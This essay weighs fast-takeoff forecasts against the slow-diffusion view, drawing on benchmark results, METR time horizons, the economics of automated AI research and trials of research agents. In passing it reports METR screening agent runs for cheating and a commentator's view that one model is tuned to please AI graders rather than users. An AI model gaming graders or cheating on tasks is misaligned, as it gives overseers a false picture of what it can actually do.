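| AI may match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Well on the way |
| AI may still fail at simple chores in 2029 | Too early to judge |
| Before strong AGI, research speeds up but not dramatically | In doubt: METR put progress at Anthropic at about twice its past rate |
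| Before strong AGI, AI cannot work alone for long periods | Looks wrong, at least for some programming |
| Strong AGI probably does not arrive before 2029 | Still open, but the *AI 2027* side may no longer expect it |
| AI cannot independently discover new science by early 2029 | In doubt, because of results in mathematics |

Test scores have risen especially fast. On ARC-AGI-3, which the statement mentions, the best score under the organisers' standard conditions rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Even Narayanan and Kapoor counted Google's operating-system project as evidence of what agents can do on long tasks. Judging the forecast about research speed depends on whether a doubling counts as "dramatic", a term the statement doesn't define.

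The forecast about science is the most interesting because it may have failed more than two years early. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The following month, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, including work on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems.

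Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a mistake in its reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim and that the result is new and worth having. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute normally waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution to one of its prize problems, so its verdict could hardly come before late 2028, only months before the statement's deadline.

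If the main results hold up, whether the forecast has failed depends on what the group meant by "science" and "independently", which it did not define. Mathematics may not count as "science" if the word means learning about the physical world, where an AI would need laboratories and experiments. Some would also deny that an AI made a discovery "independently" if it proved a theorem people had wanted for decades, because it did not choose the question. Still, few readers in November 2025 would have thought the forecast was compatible with an AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. If the proof stands, the fairest reading is that the group underestimated AI in mathematics, and that the forecast remains open for experimental science.

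This would be more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor than a high test score, because an original proof is closer to a researcher's real work. But under their theory, mathematics is also where progress should be fastest. A mistaken proof harms nobody, a computer can check many of the steps, and the AI can try again without needing permission, as it would in a hospital.

At the end of the statement, the group said they were working together on metrics that would help show, before it was too late, which future was coming. It isn't clear that any have appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor have a project for testing agents, while the AI Futures Project tracks how much AI speeds up programmers and researchers. A reader of the statement in Asterisk proposed a more precise question: would the world still be "normal" if AI did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research while people supplied the creative ideas? If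 people still did 30% of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to about 3.3 times. That would be a large acceleration, but it could not become a runaway one unless AI also took over the remaining tasks.

Both camps have kept their central claims since the statement, but the search for a disagreement that could be settled soon, which failed at the 2025 workshop, would probably succeed now. The *AI 2027* writers now think AI could well outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect strong AGI within the decade. For the first time, the two sides have a large disagreement tied to a specific date that could be settled within about a year.

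## Whether automated AI research accelerates itself

Both camps agree that AI already helps people build better AI. They disagree about whether this help compounds, so that progress would keep getting faster even if an AI company stopped hiring people and buying computers.

### A question both sides could accept

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the automation of AI research from an explosion in AI's abilities, which people often treat as one event. In the paper's terms, AI research is automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. An acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI can speed up progress without growth in anything else, such as staff or training compute. A company could hand all its research to AI and its progress could still slow, because new ideas had become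 harder to find or because the company lacked something AI could not supply.

No company will freeze its hiring and computing power to test whether automated AI research accelerates itself, so a practical question has to be a little weaker. Both sides could probably accept this one: "Before the end of 2028, will a leading AI company's algorithms improve at least three times as fast for a full year as they did in 2024, while its computing power grows no faster than it did in 2024?" Algorithms improve, in this sense, when the company needs less computation to reach a given level of AI ability. Someone with access to company records would have to judge the answer.

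If automated AI research does not accelerate itself, the fast-takeoff view would be much weaker. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder only because research becomes hundreds of times faster. Evidence that it does accelerate itself would weaken the gradual-diffusion view less, despite Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about self-improvement. AI might improve very quickly at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at work that needs scarce real-world data. Cunningham and his co-authors call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be wrong about how fast AI research speeds up but still right that AI will change fields such as medicine slowly.

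### More researchers, the same computers

Automated AI researchers need computers to run on and more computers to test their ideas. A company that automated its research could soon have far more researchers but only slightly more capacity for experiments. Forecasters disagree about whether the extra thinking can make up for the limit on experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can largely replace the other, and complements if each is of little use alone. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

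Suppose a company increases its research labour while its computers for experiments stay the same, and that the two inputs matter equally at the start. The standard formula gives these speeds, compared with the original one:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 (the borderline) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
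| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

In the top row, even a million extra researchers could not make progress more than twice as fast. The right-hand columns matter because the automated workforce could be so large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. However, computers running these automated researchers can't also run experiments.

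In the table, a better researcher counts as several ordinary ones. Better research taste would also raise the limit in the top row, from 2 to 4 if each experiment were twice as informative. So the fast-takeoff argument depends more on taste than on huge numbers of AI researchers.

The main attempt to estimate the elasticity produced two contradictory answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour are substitutes in their basic economic model, but complements in a version that accounts for the growing size of the leading AI models. Size matters because a useful experiment may have to be a certain fraction of the size of those leading models. If a company's compute and the size of its models both grow tenfold, it can run no more such experiments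 than before.

Four companies over one decade provide little evidence, and people did nearly all the research in those years. In the 2026 paper, written with Cunningham, Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed. Experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do this.

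Better algorithms may also be of little use without bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improve about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some of the benefit of new algorithms might disappear if companies stopped adding compute. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they kept buying large computers. With a fixed supply of compute, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of algorithm.

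AI companies could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A much cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, that would suggest researchers and compute are strong complements.

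Tasks that only people can do are a separate limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, and distinguishes AI that does more work per computer from AI that can do more kinds of work. In such a model, extra AI labour soon stops helping unless the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, which could remain even if AI learned to do every task.

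### What experts expect

The July 2025 workshop that led to the joint statement in Asterisk also produced a CSET report on these questions, *When AI Builds AI* by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026). Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project co-wrote it. Workshop participants agreed that leading companies already use their best models, often before public release, to build the next ones. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed about how likely it is.

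Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past one another because they imagined automation differently:

| Picture of automation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of research, each gain helps to remove the next obstacle, and research becomes 10, 100 and then 1,000 times more productive |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share of research, but its discoveries are too small to keep the process going, and capabilities level off |
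| Bottleneck | AI writes code and runs experiments, but people still have to do slower work, such as devising new research programmes |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do |

AI's share of today's research tasks would rise at first in all four cases, so a company's report of a rising share is little evidence about which one is happening. Each side can also explain away results that don't fit its view. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects research to accelerate can blame poor software that will soon be fixed, rather than limited intelligence. When AI takes over more research tasks, a skeptic can reply that it is finishing off the ones that are easiest to describe and check, and that this isn't the start of a feedback loop.

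Toner and her co-authors conclude that new data may not be enough to reconcile the two sides before an explosion happens or fails to happen. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a crux, but both sides would reduce it by writing down in advance what they would conclude from each result, as Kahneman's protocol requires. The four pictures also suggest that tracking what work is left for people would be more useful than measuring AI's share of the work, because people should have less and less to do in an explosion but keep moving to new tasks in an expanding pie.

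A month after the workshop, METR published a small study that collected such reactions as numerical estimates. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI was to make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The study measured progress in "effective compute", which counts gains from both computing power and better algorithms. If a company doubles its compute and halves the amount its algorithms need, effective compute rises fourfold. To compare models with very different abilities, forecasters had to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' economic value.

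| Situation | Experts' chance of a threefold acceleration | Superforecasters' chance |
|---|---|---|
| With no further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

This looks like an excellent crux, because a positive result would shrink the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Nearly all the movement would come from the superforecasters. Tests using day-long tasks were much less useful, because many participants already expected AI to beat people on them by 2027.

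But the experts and superforecasters, despite agreeing about research, still disagreed about its effects on society. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups imagined AI progress becoming ten times faster, because superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such effects. With only 18 participants, these figures are suggestive at best, but they support the idea that this crux could settle the disagreement about AI research without settling the one about the economy.

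### Coding, optimisation and open-ended research

Early trials gave sceptics some support. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. That result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns the tools of early 2025. In a METR survey published in May 2026 and cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The survey records opinions instead of measured work, so it does not overturn the trial, but it suggests a large change in just over a year.

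AI does best when a computer can score the result. According to the same paper, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. AI's judgement is also improving. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, a preview of its Mythos model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

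Much research has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on this kind of research, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about controlling language models' personalities, and the other about detecting when a model that analyses tables has become unreliable. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to computers for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

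They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Both authors also found the agents' early ideas similar to their own. The agents then went wrong in much the same ways:

- They gave up too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
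- They used criticism badly. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, but they responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims instead of starting again.
- They misjudged their resources. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours early.
- They forgot instructions, and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

In the paper on unreliable models, the agent tried a few methods that failed and concluded that no such method could work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A second test on the same question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar results, though this agent used its whole budget in just over two days.

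Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 of their collaborators for predictions beforehand. The collaborators gave a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. They were too pessimistic about engineering, since nine of the 11 who answered that question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor helped lead the study. Helen Toner of CSET and Steve Newman of Second Thoughts also took part, but none of the *AI 2027* writers did. The team says that some of its leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and it invites adversarial collaborations. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but their objections seem too basic for this to explain the low marks.

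Two papers are a small sample, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's ability to do AI research. No one outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of it comes from improving well-defined scores, AI could speed up research a great deal while remaining poor at open-ended work. The results fit *AI 2027*'s forecast that AI will master coding before research, but they count against the idea that mastering research follows almost automatically from mastering coding.

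### What the companies report

AI companies have published figures on their own use of AI. According to Chan and colleagues, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development by itself, under general human supervision, in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the paper isn't fully independent of the AI companies.

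The second figure is closer to what matters, but it doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74% and can try things nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could be smaller if people spend much of the time they save checking the results.

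OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. It also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of GPT-5.6 does not mention this.

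These all measure how much companies use AI, and a company can use it a great deal without making faster progress. METR's October assessment of Anthropic is more useful because METR tried to estimate the speed of progress itself. But even the doubling METR estimated does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself, because a better tool can double the speed of research once without increasing it further.

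### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to answer this. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI's ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI's ability > 1

The return to research is the ratio r from Forethought's growth equation. They set r at 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On past trends, a company gains one point on the index by making its algorithms roughly 15% more efficient. When r is 1, progress slows unless that point makes research about 15% more productive.

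They then estimated how much each point has added to productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

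The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people's impressions of their own work, and coding is only part of research. This makes the case against a self-sustaining acceleration stronger than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The threshold itself is much less certain, however. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, and Cunningham's paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Putting these figures into the formula, with everything else unchanged, gives:

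| Assumption | r | Gain needed for each point on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' central case | 1 | 15% |
| Lowest of the three estimates Chan and colleagues cite | 1.2 | 13% |
| Highest of the three | 1.9 | 8% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort triples | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last two rows, a gain of 9% would be enough. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. If research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, which OpenAI's 100-fold figure makes plausible, r is lower. And if new algorithms work well only on ever larger computers, they would improve AI's ability less once compute stopped growing.

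An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI made staff twice as productive over the first 12 points, then doubled their productivity again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the gain from each point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also say that AI has probably not reached the threshold but is likely approaching it. They rely on Cunningham's calculation, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

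Crossing the threshold would not guarantee that the acceleration lasted. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the process AI cannot improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. The estimates of r imply a much greater acceleration only if there are no bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

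Conversely, progress could keep accelerating even if better software alone were not enough. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This loop is slower, and people outside the companies can interrupt it. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects. If progress still depends on compute, the kind of political obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise could slow a takeoff even while it is confined to AI companies.

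On present evidence, AI is speeding up research, but the feedback loop probably can't yet sustain itself. A modest error in one of the underlying numbers could reverse this conclusion.

### What would change each side's mind

In March 2026, researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, suggested what companies should measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, and stress that none is reliable by itself. Several of them could separate the two views if people combined them with measurements of how fast algorithms improve:

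| What to measure | Evidence for a fast takeoff | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| How companies divide their compute | Algorithms improve much faster although compute for experiments grows at its usual rate | Progress speeds up only when compute for experiments does |
| How researchers spend their time | People have less and less research left to do | People keep finding essential new work that AI cannot do |
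| AI's role in important decisions | AI chooses which projects receive the most compute, and its choices turn out well | People keep making these choices because AI makes them badly |
| The share of spending that goes on computers instead of staff | The share rises and progress accelerates | The share rises but progress does not accelerate |
| Controlled comparisons of people with and without AI | Each new model adds more to the speed of whole projects than the last | AI speeds up coding but hardly shortens whole projects |

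The third row should matter most to Narayanan, because it resembles the evidence he asked for in his conversation with Cotra. He and Kapoor should also revise their views if agents began to produce papers that the authors in Narayanan and Kapoor's own kind of test would accept, especially on questions whose answers a computer can't score. Kokotajlo and his colleagues should revise theirs if AI took over almost all coding and algorithms still improved no faster after several generations of better models. The first row should be especially informative for them, because their forecasts depend on AI making much better use of a limited supply of experiments.

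The companies hold most of this information and have commercial reasons not to share it. The GovAI researchers therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting on how companies use compute, how much they spend on it and which important decisions they leave to AI. Outsiders could start by using public sources to estimate how many researchers the companies have and how they divide their compute. The forecasters in METR's 2025 study will need such figures soon to find out who was right, because the last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027.

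## Whether high test scores mean AI can do the job

As the joint statement showed, both camps think AI may soon match experts on most existing tests, but they disagree about how much high scores overstate its usefulness. *AI 2027* treats the remaining unreliability as a fault that developers will fix. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests leave out much of what makes a job hard, so AI could pass them all and still need people to supervise its work.

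The argument is about construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A bar exam works fairly well for people because someone who can pass it can usually also remember what a client said last week, notice that a document is missing and ask a colleague for help. The exam doesn't need to test these abilities because nearly every human candidate has them, but an AI may pass without them.

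### How quickly hard tests fell

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose very quickly.

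Some of these tests also contained mistakes. Epoch corrected 42% of FrontierMath problems in June 2026. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software faults, and found that at least 59% had checks that rejected correct repairs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the test's problems during training. Faulty checks make AI look less capable than it is, while leaked problems make it look more capable.

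Even when a test is sound, the public may learn the results late, because companies usually announce scores only when they release a model. Mogensen and Stockton report that Ajeya Cotra suggested companies publish their highest internal scores on fixed dates, perhaps every three months. Cotra expects very fast progress, but she too thinks benchmarks are likely to overstate what AI can do at work, because they leave out the messiness of the real world.

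### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, was an attempt to build a scale that would not run out so quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.
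2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours. It usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

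*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists later values: 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails to find where the curve crosses 50%, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest in the suite. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached at least 16 hours, but METR warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with that suite.

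METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That account is third-hand, but it fits the earlier trend.

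A task rated at a week on this scale would often take an experienced employee much less time, because METR compares its timings to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor who has never seen the project. The original tasks also had clear instructions and automatic scoring, involved no other people, and rarely carried a penalty for mistakes. METR itself listed most of these differences from ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the graph has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace workers. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

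Witkin goes too far. A model that can do 12-hour programming tasks can plainly do more than one limited to four-minute tasks, however the human times were measured. His criticism is much stronger against anyone who takes the hours literally. METR itself expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work, so the horizon in programming could be hundreds of times longer than in some other profession.

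### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would keep a person who failed half their assignments. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success therefore doesn't measure reliable performance at all. How much a 50% failure rate matters depends partly on how easily someone can check the result. If a computer can recognise a correct answer, a company can run the AI again until it gets one.

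But running the agent again helps with only some tasks. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks about as long as its horizon, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every attempt at every task, five attempts would have produced at least one success 97% of the time. Instead, about a third of the tasks would remain undone however often a company ran it.

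Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into a horizon at higher reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that a long task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt. If the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human work, success declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

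chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

An AI with a 16-hour half-life finishes half of 16-hour tasks and a quarter of 32-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds with probability p is the half-life times the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. It therefore succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take 16 × 0.32 hours, or a little over five hours.

METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Naam gives four hours, which is still below Ord's prediction. The last column of the table gives the values for a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

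| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's kind of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |

Since 16 hours is a minimum, the real shortfall at 80% may be larger. The 99% figures are only extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Still, on either calculation, an AI that succeeds half the time on two days' work would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take minutes.

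One explanation for the shortfall is that the AI's failure rate falls as a task goes on. It makes most of its mistakes early, perhaps by misunderstanding the assignment, and an attempt that is still on track after the first hour will probably succeed. Ord came round to this view in 2026, after other researchers had fitted more flexible curves to METR's data.

However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same shape. Suppose the AI has a half-life of 48 hours on the 60% of tasks that suit it and four hours on the rest, with a constant failure rate within each task. The mixture would still give a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 15 minutes, very close to what METR measured.

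In the invented example, a manager who could tell suitable tasks from unsuitable ones could expect 80% success on suitable tasks of up to 15 hours, but only on unsuitable ones of up to an hour and 20 minutes. A manager who couldn't tell them apart would have to distrust AI on every task. So AI could become much more useful without getting any better, as people learned which tasks to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor would count this learning as part of diffusion, which they expect to be slow.

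Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If tasks differ greatly, an AI that succeeds at a task once will probably succeed at it again. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao's analysis of five leading models on METR's original suite is evidence against a falling failure rate, though it relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm. For the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Differences between tasks seem to be at least a large part of the explanation.

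### Tests closer to paid work

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like professional work, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes several of them. GDPval v2 uses projects from consulting, finance and design, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the previous model had two months earlier. A legal test requires the AI to find facts in several documents and meet every requirement of a detailed brief, and a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to zero. OpenAI says the new model passed this test more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though its pass rate could still be low. All these results come from OpenAI, which sells the model.

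A test with real spreadsheets and reports is more informative about reliability, because the AI answers each question five times. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It could have got up to four out of five right on each of the others, so its average score on a single attempt is between 62.5% and 92.5%. Even if it were 92.5%, an investment firm's analysts would have to check every answer unless they knew which ones were unstable.

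Models have done worse in independent tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Epoch is a single research organisation with demanding readers, so other employers might have lower standards. But Epoch makes some of the best-known benchmarks, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against them.

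People who judge a whole piece of work tend to be stricter than automatic checks. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be something nobody wants to maintain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in a project where volunteers compete to make an AI model learn faster, the maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

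Models seem particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most users' reactions have also been negative. If he is right, training against automatic graders could raise scores on automatically graded tests faster than it improves the model's work.

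### Has the gap shrunk?

Proponents of a fast takeoff can accept all of this and still expect the gap to close soon. METR has found exponential growth in fields other than software, starting from different levels. It has also found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, and it expects the same of higher reliability levels. On this view, messy work is a few doublings behind clean tests. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons people infer from general capability scores are 33 times as long as the one he finds in OpenAI's internal work. That is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the latest rate. Part of the gap may also come from the unit of measurement, since an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed.

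OpenAI's own records provide a rough check. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the company's agents now complete twice as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks staff give them as they did in March. The horizons in the lower half of the table come from fitting a curve like METR's to the two success rates for each period.

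| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon on real work grew about 2.6-fold in roughly seven months. METR's horizon would have grown nearly fourfold over the same period if it doubled every 3.6 months, so performance on real work improved quickly but fell further behind performance on the tests. The 80% horizon on real work hardly grew. That figure is the least certain because it lies far outside the range of the data, but Naam, using more of OpenAI's records, also finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

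The comparison may understate AI's abilities. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they chose harder ones, the models improved faster than it appears. Ambiguous requests or broken tools also caused some failures. Naam tried to allow for these and says his conclusions hardly change.

The failures suggest that the type of task matters more than its length. Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled and success on the shorter ones doubled, but agents still failed at more than half of the shorter ones. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Developers might fix such weaknesses one at a time and quite quickly, as Cotra has suggested to Narayanan, but we can't predict when from a trend in task length.

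The evidence so far supports only part of the fast-takeoff reply. AI is getting much better at real work, but more slowly than METR's trend and the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the company with the most detailed public figures, the gap between AI's test scores and its performance at real work has probably grown.

### What an employer would have to see

To settle this crux, someone would have to test whether AI can do long, messy, unseen work as reliably as employers demand. A fair test might collect week-long assignments from many firms after the AI's training had ended, so that it could not have seen them. The AI would receive the same vague instructions, old files and access to colleagues as an employee. Whoever assigned the work would decide whether to accept it, without knowing whether the AI or a person had done it. Professionals would do a sample of the same assignments to show how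 often people fail, since an AI shouldn't have to be perfect.

Such a test would need many assignments to show high reliability. To be 95% confident that an AI succeeds at least 90% of the time, the testers would need 29 successes in a row. For 99%, they would need 299. At 40 hours each, 299 assignments would take about 12,000 hours, or roughly six years of one person's work, and a single failure would mean more were needed. For surgery or air traffic control, even 99% would be far too low. A first test would therefore do better to cover ordinary office work and compare the AI's acceptance rate with that of professionals.

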